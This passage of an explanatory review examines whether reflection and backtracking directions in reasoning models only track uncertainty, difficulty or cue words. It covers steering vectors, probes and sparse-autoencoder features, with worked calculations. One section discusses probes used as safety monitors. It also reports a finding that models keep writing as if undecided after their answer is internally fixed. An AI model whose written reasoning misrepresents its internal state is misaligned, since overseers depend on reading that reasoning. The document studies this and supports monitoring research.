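# Are reasoning behaviour features just proxies for model uncertainty?

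## Reflection directions and the uncertainty question

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. Researchers call the chain of thought from one attempt at a problem a trace. Partway through a trace, the model often goes back over what it has written and sometimes abandons it. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that accompany these moments, and they can make the moments more or less frequent by strengthening or weakening a pattern. It is less clear whether a pattern represents the act of reconsidering or something simpler that tends to go along with it, such as the model's uncertainty or the problem's difficulty.

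*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints a trace in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model, shows this behaviour on a grade-school arithmetic problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model subtracts 7 from 16, multiplies 9 by 2 and gets $18. The next paragraph of the trace begins "Wait, let me double-check my steps" and repeats the calculation, with the same result. The model then assigns letters to the quantities, writes out equations and gets $18 a third time.

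The model may have written "Wait" because it doubted the 18, even though that answer was right and the problem is easy. Training may instead have left it with a routine of rechecking any result, however confident it is. Or the word may follow mainly from its place in the text, just after a sentence that contains a result. Models often return to an answer they have already given. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted answers in the traces of three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed that answer about five to nine times on average before stopping.

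### Directions, probes and steering

In reflection, the model reviews or checks what it has already written, as in the duck problem. In backtracking, it leaves its current line or answer and reconsiders. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, using the riddle "What has cities, but no houses?", whose answer is a map. The model considers a city without residential buildings, finds that this fits badly, and turns with a "Wait" to the idea of something that only displays cities. They label backtracking sentences like this separately from sentences that state uncertainty, such as "That might be a stretch, though."

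A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property, and the residual stream's projection on it measures how much of that property is present. Researchers usually compute a behaviour direction as a difference in means. For reflection, they average the activations at steps where the model reflects and subtract the average at steps where it does not. If the vectors had only two entries and the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), so only the first entry would separate the two kinds of step.

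Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see what changes. In the toy case, adding (2, 0) to a non-reflecting state of (1, 5) gives (3, 5), whose first entry now looks like that of a reflecting state. If the direction affects reflection, the model should reflect more. Venhoff and colleagues steered three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters using a backtracking direction. The models backtracked more often when the direction was added and less often when it was subtracted.

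A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard people find a competition mathematics problem, using only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The best probe's ranking of the problems correlated with the human ranking at 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature might be active on program code, another on the word "wait".

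The case for a link with uncertainty starts with a probe by Yan and colleagues. They projected the activations at the end of each trace onto the reflection direction at every layer, then trained a classifier on the projections to predict whether the answer was correct. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance level. The classifier reached 0.850 for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.772 for an 8-billion one, but only 0.564 for QwQ-32B, the largest of the three. They concluded that the reflection direction encodes the model's uncertainty. Like most work in this area, the study used open-weight models of up to about 32 billion parameters, because the methods need access to activations.

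### Entropy, confidence, difficulty and correctness

The conclusion about uncertainty relied on a classifier that predicted correctness. This shift is easy to miss because several quantities usually rise and fall together when a model has difficulty with a problem.

Token entropy is the spread of the model's probability distribution over the next token. If pⱼ is the probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary, then

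H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

A model that gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.06, while an even split between two tokens gives log 2, or about 0.69. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote when answering competition problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth exceeded 0.672, so an even split between two options is enough to put a token in the top fifth. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose".

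Confidence is the model's degree of certainty that its answer is correct. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they ask the model to state it (verbal confidence), decode it from activations with a probe, or have the model answer many times and check how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy is based on the third method and applies the token entropy formula to groups of answers with the same meaning instead of to tokens. If ten attempts at the duck problem use different wordings but all end in 18, semantic entropy is zero, however high the token entropy was. Calibration is how closely stated or decoded confidence matches the actual rate of being correct. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

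Difficulty is how likely solvers are to get a problem wrong, and it stays the same for every attempt at that problem. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates it as the share of eight models that get the problem wrong. The choice of solvers matters a good deal, since on two sets of mathematics problems the ranking based on those models had correlations of only 0.35 and 0.54 with human-based difficulty ratings. Finally, correctness is whether a particular answer matches the reference answer, and the model has no direct access to whether it does.

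In each pair, one can occur without the other. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example of high entropy without any doubt about the answer. A model may give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", which barely differ in meaning, and the choice doesn't affect the argument.

A model that follows a tempting shortcut on a hard problem can report near-certainty in a wrong answer. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) compared confident errors with confident correct answers on factual questions and found that the internal states behind the errors were not clearly more sensitive to small disturbances.

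Bao and colleagues give an example of the reverse case, a correct but unstable answer. Qwen3-8B solved a problem about a complex number that three quarters of the reference models failed. The researchers then gave it seven versions that changed the wording or layout but not the mathematics. It chose the right option twice and a wrong option three times, and gave no readable answer twice. Difficulty and confidence can also be mismatched in the other direction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence rises strongly with accuracy but falls too little as tasks get harder.

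Some of these quantities are only loosely related. In the mathematics experiments of Bao and colleagues, average token entropy correlated with difficulty at only 0.26 on one problem set and 0.24 on the other, while semantic entropy correlated at about 0.51 on both. High token entropy before a "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the problem was hard, and it may mean only that several wordings were available.

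The correctness classifier in *ReflCtrl* has the same gap. Models fail hard problems more often, so a direction that encoded only a problem's difficulty, and not the model's certainty, would also predict correctness. Yan and colleagues acknowledge a related confound in their data. Reflection made up 25.8% of the steps on easy questions and 37.5% on hard ones. Within each band of difficulty, the rate of reflection did not correlate with correctness.

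### Two meanings of "just a proxy"

Calling the reflection direction a proxy for uncertainty can mean two things. It can mean that "reflection direction" and "uncertainty direction" are two names for the same thing in the model. It can also mean that the two are correlated but separate, each with its own causes and effects. The reflection direction could then be a useful guide to uncertainty, as the number of open umbrellas in a street is a guide to rain. But changing it might not change the model's uncertainty, just as opening more umbrellas does not make the street wet.

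Yan and colleagues give both readings in a single sentence of *ReflCtrl*. They write that the direction encodes uncertainty, which suggests that the two are the same thing, and that uncertainty is a key trigger of reflection, which requires uncertainty to be separate from reflection and to act on it. A correlation between the direction and correctness cannot show which reading is right.

### Five accounts and their predictions

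According to the same-variable account, the behaviour direction is an uncertainty direction. If researchers fit one direction to reflecting steps and another to low confidence, the two should nearly coincide, and steering with either should change both how much the model reflects and how confident it says it is.

On the upstream-cause account, the model represents uncertainty separately, and uncertainty helps trigger the behaviour. Raising uncertainty should therefore produce more backtracking, but pushing the model to backtrack need not increase its uncertainty. Venhoff and colleagues found a moderate positive similarity between their directions for backtracking and for stating uncertainty, and suggested that models often express doubt before changing course. They still describe the two as different mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues report an asymmetry like the one predicted. A confidence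 direction shifts backtracking, but a direction fitted to committing or backtracking hardly shifts stated confidence.

On the common-cause account, difficulty produces both uncertainty and reflection, and neither causes the other. Lugoloobi and Russell used probes to find information about difficulty that is present before the trace begins. This information could set the rate of rechecking and the level of confidence independently. The account predicts that uncertainty and reflection will not be associated across repeated attempts at the same problem, because difficulty is then constant.

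According to the surface-cue account, the direction tracks words, position or style. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features that earlier methods would label reasoning features because they are more active on reasoning text than on other text. Inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of them, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They point out that a feature that only detects "wait" would pass the usual selection test, and that steering with it could make the model write "wait" more often without changing how it reasons.

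*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) provides good evidence against the surface-cue account. It studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and used the router's scores to classify pieces of a trace into six behaviours, including reflection. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this classifier reached 0.709, compared with 0.566 for one that saw only word frequencies. Ignoring the first five tokens of each piece, where a "Wait" would normally appear, lowered the result only from 0.693 to 0.677. These results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, who examined single features that separate reasoning text from other text, whereas the router study combined many signals to tell one kind of reasoning step from another. A behaviour can be detectable from the model's whole state even if no single feature captures it, so the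 surface-cue account is a serious objection to claims about individual features but a weaker one to claims about the model.

Last, on the separate-trigger account, the behaviour has its own trigger, such as detection of a specific error. A model might be confident in its general approach, write 7 × 8 = 54, and backtrack because part of the network detects the error. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a direction that induces backtracking in one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model without directly raising the probability of "Wait". The direction did not cleanly match where backtracking occurred, and they suggest it is one of several heuristics behind the behaviour.

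The table sets out what each account predicts in its pure form. "Angle" refers to the behaviour direction and an independently fitted uncertainty direction.

| Account | Angle | Steering | Attempts at the same problem | Rewording the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-variable | Close to parallel | Either direction changes both behaviour and confidence | Behaviour follows uncertainty; its direction adds no further information | Little effect if uncertainty stays the same |
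| Upstream-cause | Any angle, often some overlap | Uncertainty changes behaviour; behaviour need not change confidence | Uncertainty rises before the behaviour | Little effect if uncertainty stays the same |
| Common-cause | Some overlap if both carry difficulty | Neither changes the other; changing perceived difficulty changes both | The association disappears | Little effect if difficulty stays the same |
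| Surface-cue | Little overlap, unless doubtful wording defined both | More or fewer cue words, with no real change in checking or confidence | Direction follows wording and position | Large effect: removing the cue lowers the projection, inserting it raises it |
| Separate-trigger | Little overlap | Behaviour changes without confidence; confidence has little effect on behaviour | Behaviour follows the trigger, even at steady confidence | Little effect if the trigger remains |

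No single test settles whether reflection directions just track uncertainty. A small angle between the reflection and uncertainty directions is consistent with both representing the same variable, but it could also arise because the examples used to find them came from hard problems. Steering and comparisons within one problem are better at separating these explanations, while rewording mainly tests for surface cues.

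The accounts can also each be partly true. A model could backtrack sometimes because its confidence is low and sometimes because it has detected an error, and hard problems could make both more common. The way researchers compute behaviour directions makes mixtures likely. Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of property directions, each multiplied by the amount of that property present. The difference in means between two classes is then a sum of the same directions, each multiplied by the difference in the average amount of that property. If reflecting steps contain more "Wait", come from harder problems and follow lower confidence, the resulting direction includes a share of all three, plus whatever belongs to reflection itself, and the sensible question is how large each share is.

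### What depends on the answer

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes, which began as a diagnostic technique, have become active safety monitors. Suppose an operator runs a reflection probe over a coding assistant's traces and it fires. On the same-variable account, this is a sign of low confidence, and the operator might send the answer to a person for review. If the probe fires because the model has detected an error, the useful response is to read the step just before. If the probe responds to wording, the alarm carries little information, and a model with a different writing style might not set it off.

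Reading the reasoning trace is no substitute for probing the model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two models with 671 and 120 billion parameters, far larger than most in this field. On easier questions, which mostly needed recall, probes could decode the final answer from activations well before the text revealed it, while the model went on writing as if undecided. Backtracking and similar turns nevertheless occurred almost exclusively in responses where the decoded confidence shifted a lot. Results were inconsistent on whether a turn coincides with a shift at the same step. A monitor for backtracking might therefore provide useful information about a whole response but be unreliable about the sentence that triggered it.

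The other use is saving computation. Yan and colleagues subtracted the reflection direction from a 14-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, which shortened the average trace by 43.2% and lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. On harder problems from competition mathematics, the same strength of steering lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.2 points on problems it usually solved and 6.8 points on those it solved 50% to 80% of the time, though there were only 41 of the latter. Accuracy hardly changed on problems it mostly failed. Some of the checks evidently helped, and they seem to have mattered most on problems where the model could either succeed or fail.

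A method for shortening traces has to remove checks like the one in the duck problem and keep the other kind, which it can't do with a poor proxy. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the popular idea of choosing which sentences of a trace to keep by their entropy. Across six models, neither high-entropy nor low-entropy selection did significantly better than choosing sentences at random. Selecting by behaviour has gone better. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng edited the routing to experts associated with planning, reflection or restatement, and reduced generated tokens by a median of 30.4% with accuracy never falling by more than half a point. Low confidence is also an imperfect sign of overthinking, because a model's confidence can also be low when the problem is hard and the extra work is needed. *Think Less, Locally* (2026)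 therefore uses low and unstable confidence to find places where a model may be overthinking, then has a separate judge read the reasoning at each one.

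## How reflection and backtracking directions are extracted

How much a reflection direction captures model uncertainty depends on the examples researchers use to compute it. They have to decide where one reasoning step ends and the next begins, which steps count as reflection, which token's activations to average and what to subtract from that average. Each choice can make the direction encode confidence, difficulty or wording as well as reflection.

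### From a trace to a direction

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of the procedure that later methods adopted. They collected traces from reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters working on competition mathematics. These models usually put a blank line between steps, so the researchers split each trace at the blank lines. They then used keywords to sort the steps into execution (working through the problem), reflection and transition (switching to another approach).

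*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which reuses the method, gives the keyword rules. A step is a transition if it starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach". It is a reflection if it starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "let me check" or "make sure". All other steps are classed as execution.

Next, Chen and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the blank-line token of each step, averaged it within each class and subtracted:

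S = (mean over execution steps) − (mean over reflection and transition steps)

Because of the order of subtraction, adding S makes the model reflect less. They chose a layer by checking how well each one separated the classes. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, execution steps hardly overlapped with the others at layer 20, while early layers barely separated them. Reflection and transition steps stayed close to each other, which is one reason to merge them. To steer the model, they added S at the end of every reasoning step. This raised the small model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 67.0% to 78.0%, and shortened its average output from 4,526 to 3,154 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model gained only 0.6 points.

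The choice of token affects what the activation can encode. By the end of a step, the model has already processed any "Wait" at its start, so the activation can encode that word as well as the act of checking. Just before the step, the model hasn't yet processed the word, though the activation may well contain information about which word is likely to come next.

### Separate labels for backtracking and uncertainty

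Venhoff and colleagues labelled backtracking and uncertainty separately, using a judge model instead of keywords. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and collected traces of up to 1,000 tokens from three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o then split each trace into passages and gave each passage one of six labels. Its instructions defined backtracking as the reasoning model deciding to change its approach, and uncertainty estimation as the reasoning model stating its uncertainty.

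For each label, they averaged the activations over the token just before each passage and up to ten tokens of the passage. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset, rather than over unlabelled text. This makes little difference, because if a behaviour takes up a share q of all tokens, subtracting the overall mean gives (1 − q) times the ordinary difference in means, which is a shorter vector in the same direction.

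They computed a candidate direction at every layer and used gradients to estimate how much adding it would change the model's next-token probabilities, which avoided running the model again for each candidate. They kept the layer with the largest effect but skipped early layers where the directions closely resembled the vectors for individual tokens, since a direction found there might represent a word. The layers selected for backtracking and uncertainty were the same in two models (layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter model and layer 29 in the 14-billion one) and adjacent in the smallest (layers 17 and 18).

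On 50 new tasks, steering with the uncertainty direction changed how often the models stated uncertainty, just as steering with the backtracking direction changed how often they backtracked. Because of these results, the researchers think the two behaviours have different mechanisms, even though their directions are moderately similar (most other pairs of behaviours had low similarity). But the results don't show that the mechanisms are different, because they would be the same if the two directions were identical. It would be more informative to know whether steering with the backtracking direction leaves statements of uncertainty unchanged.

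Their second direction is also a questionable measure of uncertainty, because it is based on GPT-4o's labels of what the model wrote. In a problem about drawing cards, for example, GPT-4o labelled "Hmm, let's see" as uncertainty estimation. The resulting direction is itself a behaviour direction, for writing hesitant sentences. A model can write such sentences out of habit or be unsure without writing any. The moderate similarity is therefore between two writing behaviours, and we can infer little from it about how either relates to the model's confidence in its answer.

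### Why the recipe mixes variables

With just two properties, it is possible to calculate how large a share of a difference in means could be uncertainty. Let U and B be separate directions for uncertainty and reflection, each of length 1, and let u and b be the amounts of each at a given step. The activation is then

h = m + u·U + b·B + noise

where m is whatever all steps have in common. Subtracting the class means removes m and, with enough examples, the noise. What remains is

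d = Δu·U + Δb·B

where Δu and Δb are the gaps between the two classes in average uncertainty and average reflection. If U and B are at right angles, the cosine between d and the uncertainty direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is

cos(d, U) = Δu / √(Δu² + Δb²)

With gaps of 0.8 and 1.0, the cosine is 0.8 / 1.28, or about 0.62. A researcher who found this value might conclude that reflection is largely uncertainty, even though the calculation assumed that the two have nothing in common inside the model. The overlap comes entirely from the examples. In the same model, examples with an uncertainty gap of 0.2 would give a cosine of 0.20, and examples with a gap of 2 would give 0.89.

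The mixture also makes it hard to tell reflection from uncertainty with a monitor based on the direction. A state with one unit of reflection and no uncertainty has a projection of 0.78 on the normalised direction, compared with 0.62 for a state with one unit of uncertainty and no reflection. Steering with the direction changes both, so we can't tell which one caused a change in behaviour.

A low cosine also doesn't show that d contains little uncertainty. If we add a third variable, the presence of a cue word, with its own perpendicular direction and a gap of 1.5, the cosine with uncertainty drops to 0.41, although the uncertainty component of d is unchanged.

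Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, developed a similar model of the keyword recipe. In it, the activation at a supposed reflection contains the behaviour direction only if the language model is really committed to reflecting there, which happens with some probability p. The rest of the activation is context, such as the subject of the question and the state of the argument. Subtracting one class mean from the other then leaves the behaviour direction multiplied by the average p, plus any difference in context. They first assume that the context cancels, but later say that some of it remains, because reflections tend to occur at harder or more uncertain points while execution steps are mostly routine.

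To estimate p, they took 541 places where keywords indicated reflection or a change of approach in traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They cut each trace just before the keyword step and had the model continue it ten times. In 93.3% of cases the behaviour did not reliably recur, and the average p was 0.167. In the toy calculation, reducing the reflection gap from 1.0 to 0.167 while keeping the uncertainty gap at 0.8 would raise the cosine with uncertainty from 0.62 to 0.98.

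That figure is pessimistic, because a check that the model would write in only one of six continuations is still a check, and the activations during that step may represent it well. But the experiment suggests that many of the keyword examples contain only a weak signal of the behaviour, so everything else in those examples has more influence on the extracted direction.

Zhuang and colleagues kept only the places where the behaviour returned in at least eight continuations out of ten, and removed the four main directions along which the activations for different questions vary. Steering with the resulting direction gave 78.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 73.4% for the original recipe and 60.8% without steering. Most of the improvement came from the filtering. Accuracy doesn't show whether the new direction contains less uncertainty. Testing that would require examples matched on confidence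 or a way to subtract confidence out.

### What else differs between the classes

The classes differ most obviously in their opening words, since the keyword recipe uses those words to define them. But the same opening word can serve different purposes within a class. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, the model is typically reconsidering or extending its reasoning, while after it the model has usually reached the solution and is double-checking. The keyword recipe puts both uses in one class, even though confidence is presumably low before the jump and high after it. If uncertainty is 1 unit above average at the early waits and 0.5 below average at the late ones, an even mix gives a gap of 0.25, while early waits alone give a gap of 1. Two research groups could therefore follow the same recipe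 on different problems and get directions that contain quite different amounts of uncertainty.

Zhuang and colleagues note that reflections and execution steps also tend to fall at different points in the trace. The direction may therefore partly track how far along the model is. Response length is a related problem. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on activations from the ends of reasoning steps and found that its features clustered by response length, most clearly in the middle and later layers, where reflection also stood out best from other steps.

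Pooling examples from different problems can introduce difficulty into the extracted direction, even if difficulty has no effect on any individual step. Suppose an easy trace has 10 execution steps and 2 reflections, and a hard one has 20 of each. In the pooled data, 91% of the reflections come from the hard problem, but only 67% of the execution steps do. The difference in means therefore includes difficulty, even though both kinds of step within each trace come from the same problem. Subtracting within each trace before averaging, as Zhuang and colleagues do, removes anything that stays constant through the trace, but not things that change during it, such as confidence.

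The imbalance in this example is realistic. *ReflCtrl*, whose reflection direction started the debate about uncertainty, also found more reflection on hard questions. In Chen and colleagues' data, the average length of correct answers rose with difficulty from 1,534 to 3,323 tokens. Among problems of similar difficulty, failed attempts contained more steps than successful ones, mainly because of extra reflections and transitions and the work that followed them. A direction built from pooled steps could therefore predict failure by tracking difficulty, length or the number of earlier failed attempts in the trace, even if it contained no estimate of confidence.

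### Choosing features by vocabulary

Researchers train an SAE's dictionary on unlabelled activations and only afterwards look for the features they want. They still need a rule for choosing among tens of thousands of features, and that rule can reintroduce the problems of using labelled classes.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. To select features, they looked for words that were much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in reference solutions to the same problems. They removed words that are common in books generally, then chose ten by hand as the model's reasoning vocabulary. They wanted words that express uncertainty (such as "perhaps"), reflection (such as "however") and exploration (such as "alternatively").

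Their ReasonScore measures how strongly a feature's activity concentrates around these words:

ReasonScoreᵢ = Rᵢ · Hᵢ^0.7 − Nᵢ

Rᵢ is feature i's share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and Nᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, and is 1 if it responds equally to all of them. About 200 features scored in the top 0.3%. The researchers read examples of text that activated each one and kept 46 that they interpreted as representing uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

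They then amplified features while the model worked on the benchmarks AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The table gives the results for their example features from the three categories. Accuracy is based on a majority vote over four answers, and length is in thousands of tokens.

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024: accuracy, length | MATH-500: accuracy, length | GPQA Diamond: accuracy, length |
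|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3%, 12.4 | 93.2%, 3.9 | 50.0%, 7.9 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7%, 12.0 | 95.0%, 3.6 | 53.0%, 7.5 |
| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0%, 12.8 | 94.2%, 4.2 | 53.0%, 8.1 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7%, 14.7 | 95.4%, 4.1 | 52.0%, 8.5 |
| 46691 (reflection) | 56.7%, 14.0 | 94.2%, 4.2 | 54.0%, 8.0 |

The gains are less impressive than they look. AIME has 30 problems, so the largest improvement amounts to four problems. Most of the tested features had also been picked from the 46 because they did best on MATH-500, one of the three benchmarks. Across all 46, nine raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least half a point and eight lowered it by two to four points.

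Amplifying the reflection features made traces longer on all three benchmarks, as expected, while amplifying the uncertainty feature made them shorter. If the uncertainty feature represented the doubt that leads the model to check its work, amplifying it should have produced more checking. One feature is not much evidence, but the result fits poorly with the idea that uncertainty and reflection are the same variable in this model.

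ReasonScore cannot separate the three categories, because it treats all ten words as one group. It also gives lower scores to features that respond to only one category. A feature that responds equally to three uncertainty words and to none of the other seven has an H of 0.48, which reduces the positive part of its score by about 40%, whereas a feature that responds equally to all ten words has no reduction. People later sorted the features into uncertainty, exploration and reflection by reading the text around each activation, so a feature labelled "uncertainty" is one that is active where the text sounds hesitant. The researchers never compared a feature's activity with the model's confidence or accuracy.

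They also looked for the 46 features in the base model, the version without reasoning training, and found none. After they retrained the SAE on both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% of the features appeared, depending on the order of training. They take this as evidence that the features are specific to reasoning. But their matching rule would miss a feature whose direction had shifted, and Ward and colleagues obtained a working backtracking direction from a base model's activations.

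Zhang and colleagues came closer to comparing uncertainty with reflection directly. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they searched for the combination of SAE features that most reduced the entropy of the next token. The features in this combination, which they call a confidence vector, partly overlapped with the regions where they had found reflection and backtracking. Steering with the vector on AIME 2025 problems cut the average number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell by one problem out of 30.

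This result may not show that confidence controls reflection. The intervention changed the final layer's output at the token that closes each step. No later layer uses that output, so the intervention can only change the probabilities of the next token, the first of the next step. In effect, it made the model less likely to begin a step with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and the most frequent opening words did shift from these to words and numbers used in calculation. Low entropy at the start of a step may mean only that the model goes on calculating, whatever its confidence in the answer.

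### Testing features with inserted words and counterexamples

The token-insertion study by Ma and colleagues covered six models. One was the DeepSeek-R1 distillation that Galichin and colleagues used, with the same SAE. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 short pieces of reasoning text with 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text and selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two.

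In the first test, they found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text, for example three tokens into a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting the tokens at the front or scattering them, and classified each feature by its strongest response. The share of features that responded ranged from 45% to 90% overall. In the DeepSeek model, it was 77% on a mathematics dataset and 59% on a more general one.

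These totals include weak responses. For large effects alone (a rise in average activity of at least 0.8 standard deviations), the range is 23% to 66%, except in Gemma-2-9B, an older model, where it is about 6% to 8%. Taking the best of eight attempts also makes a response easier to find. These features commonly depend on cue words, but the extent varies a lot with the model and the SAE.

Features that passed the first test went on to a second. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a description of what each feature detects, then tried to write counterexamples to the idea that it detects reasoning. One kind was non-reasoning text that matched the description and produced more than half of the feature's maximum activity on reasoning text. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that had strongly activated the feature, where activity fell below 5% of the maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find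 three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features examined in this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. For example, one feature that was active on arithmetic problems turned out to respond to a first-person style of planning. It was also active on "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", from a passage about assembling a bookshelf, but not on a paraphrase that solved one of the arithmetic problems in an impersonal style.

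This example also shows how strict the test is, since Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, and working out which board goes at the bottom is arguably planning. The failure on the paraphrase is harder to attribute to strictness, because the paraphrase changed only the style and kept the reasoning the same.

They also offer a mathematical explanation of why SAEs might favour cue words. Suppose reasoning activations consist of a fixed cue component of size a and a varied component of total size b, spread evenly over many directions. SAE training penalises each feature used. With a penalty weight λ, the SAE recovers the cue at strength a − λ/2 but drops any part of the varied component smaller than λ/2. If a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5 and the varied component covers 100 directions, each direction typically has a size of about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.25. The SAE then keeps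 the cue at 0.75 and, by their bound, at most 1.4% of the squared size of the rest. The model could therefore represent a good deal about reasoning that the SAE discards.

In the same toy model, switching from SAE features to a difference in means, which involves no such penalty, doesn't by itself remove the problem. The varied component averages to zero across examples, so subtracting one mean from another would also leave only the cue.

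The conclusion became more cautious between versions. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 59% to 94% of features responded to inserted tokens and concluded that such features primarily capture linguistic correlates of reasoning. The latest version says that contrasts in activity are "not, by themselves, sufficient evidence for monosemantic reasoning features", meaning features that represent only reasoning. It allows that a feature may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many features.

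The study raises doubts about reflection and backtracking directions but does not refute them. It found its features by comparing reasoning with web text, which differ in style throughout, whereas these directions are usually extracted by comparing steps within traces from the same model. It also did not test the 46 features from Galichin and colleagues, because it selected features by a different rule. However, nobody has shown that directions extracted with keywords would pass the same tests, and a cue word is part of how those directions are defined.

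### Word-sensitive features with real effects

A feature can respond to a word and still play a causal role. Ma and colleagues accept this and write that their results do not reduce the value of such features for steering. They also cite earlier work in which replacing the token that ends a trace with "wait" improved accuracy on competition problems. The model's continuation depends on the words already in the text, so a feature that only raises the probability of "wait" can lead the model to actually check its reasoning.

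*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the extreme case of features that are active on just one word and its variants. Deleting these features lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across several models and SAEs. But with one family of SAEs, the word almost always recovered to near its original rank, which suggests that other features can compensate. The experiment did not measure effects on reasoning.

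Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, also looked at what follows "wait". In an 8-billion-parameter model, they searched activations at the token just before "wait" for features that raised or lowered its probability, and steered with the 50 strongest of each kind. Some features changed how the model reasoned about the test problem, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. The model went back to its initial approach, wrapped up with an answer or repeatedly wrote that it didn't know. But many of the features that raised the probability of "wait" only made the model write the word over and over. Selecting features by their effect on that probability therefore doesn't distinguish those that seem to control a whole pattern of reasoning from those that seem to control a single word.

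A more direct test is to suppress the words and see whether the behaviour stops. Chen and colleagues did this as a comparison for their steering method, by lowering the model's scores for words such as "wait" and "alternatively". In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.6 points, compared with 11.0 points from steering, so much of the benefit of steering a small model may come from changing which words it writes. In the 32-billion-parameter model, penalising the words lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, while steering raised it by 0.6. Chen and colleagues also found that penalising some cue words led to more reflections and transitions with other wording, so something other than the words, possibly low confidence, was prompting the model to reconsider.

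## Calibration probes and problem difficulty

To test whether low confidence leads a model to reflect, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. They often train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct, and treat the probe's output as the model's internal confidence. These probes often predict correctness well, but much of their success may come from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones rather than from detecting whether a particular attempt is going well.

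### Training and scoring a correctness probe

The training data come from the model's own attempts. Researchers have the model solve a set of problems, mark each answer as correct (y = 1) or incorrect (y = 0), and record the activation vector h at a chosen token of each attempt. The simplest probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

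p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 2 gives p = 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which is largest for confident predictions that turn out wrong. The weight vector w is a direction in activation space, so researchers can compare it with a reflection direction. They then test the probe on new problems.

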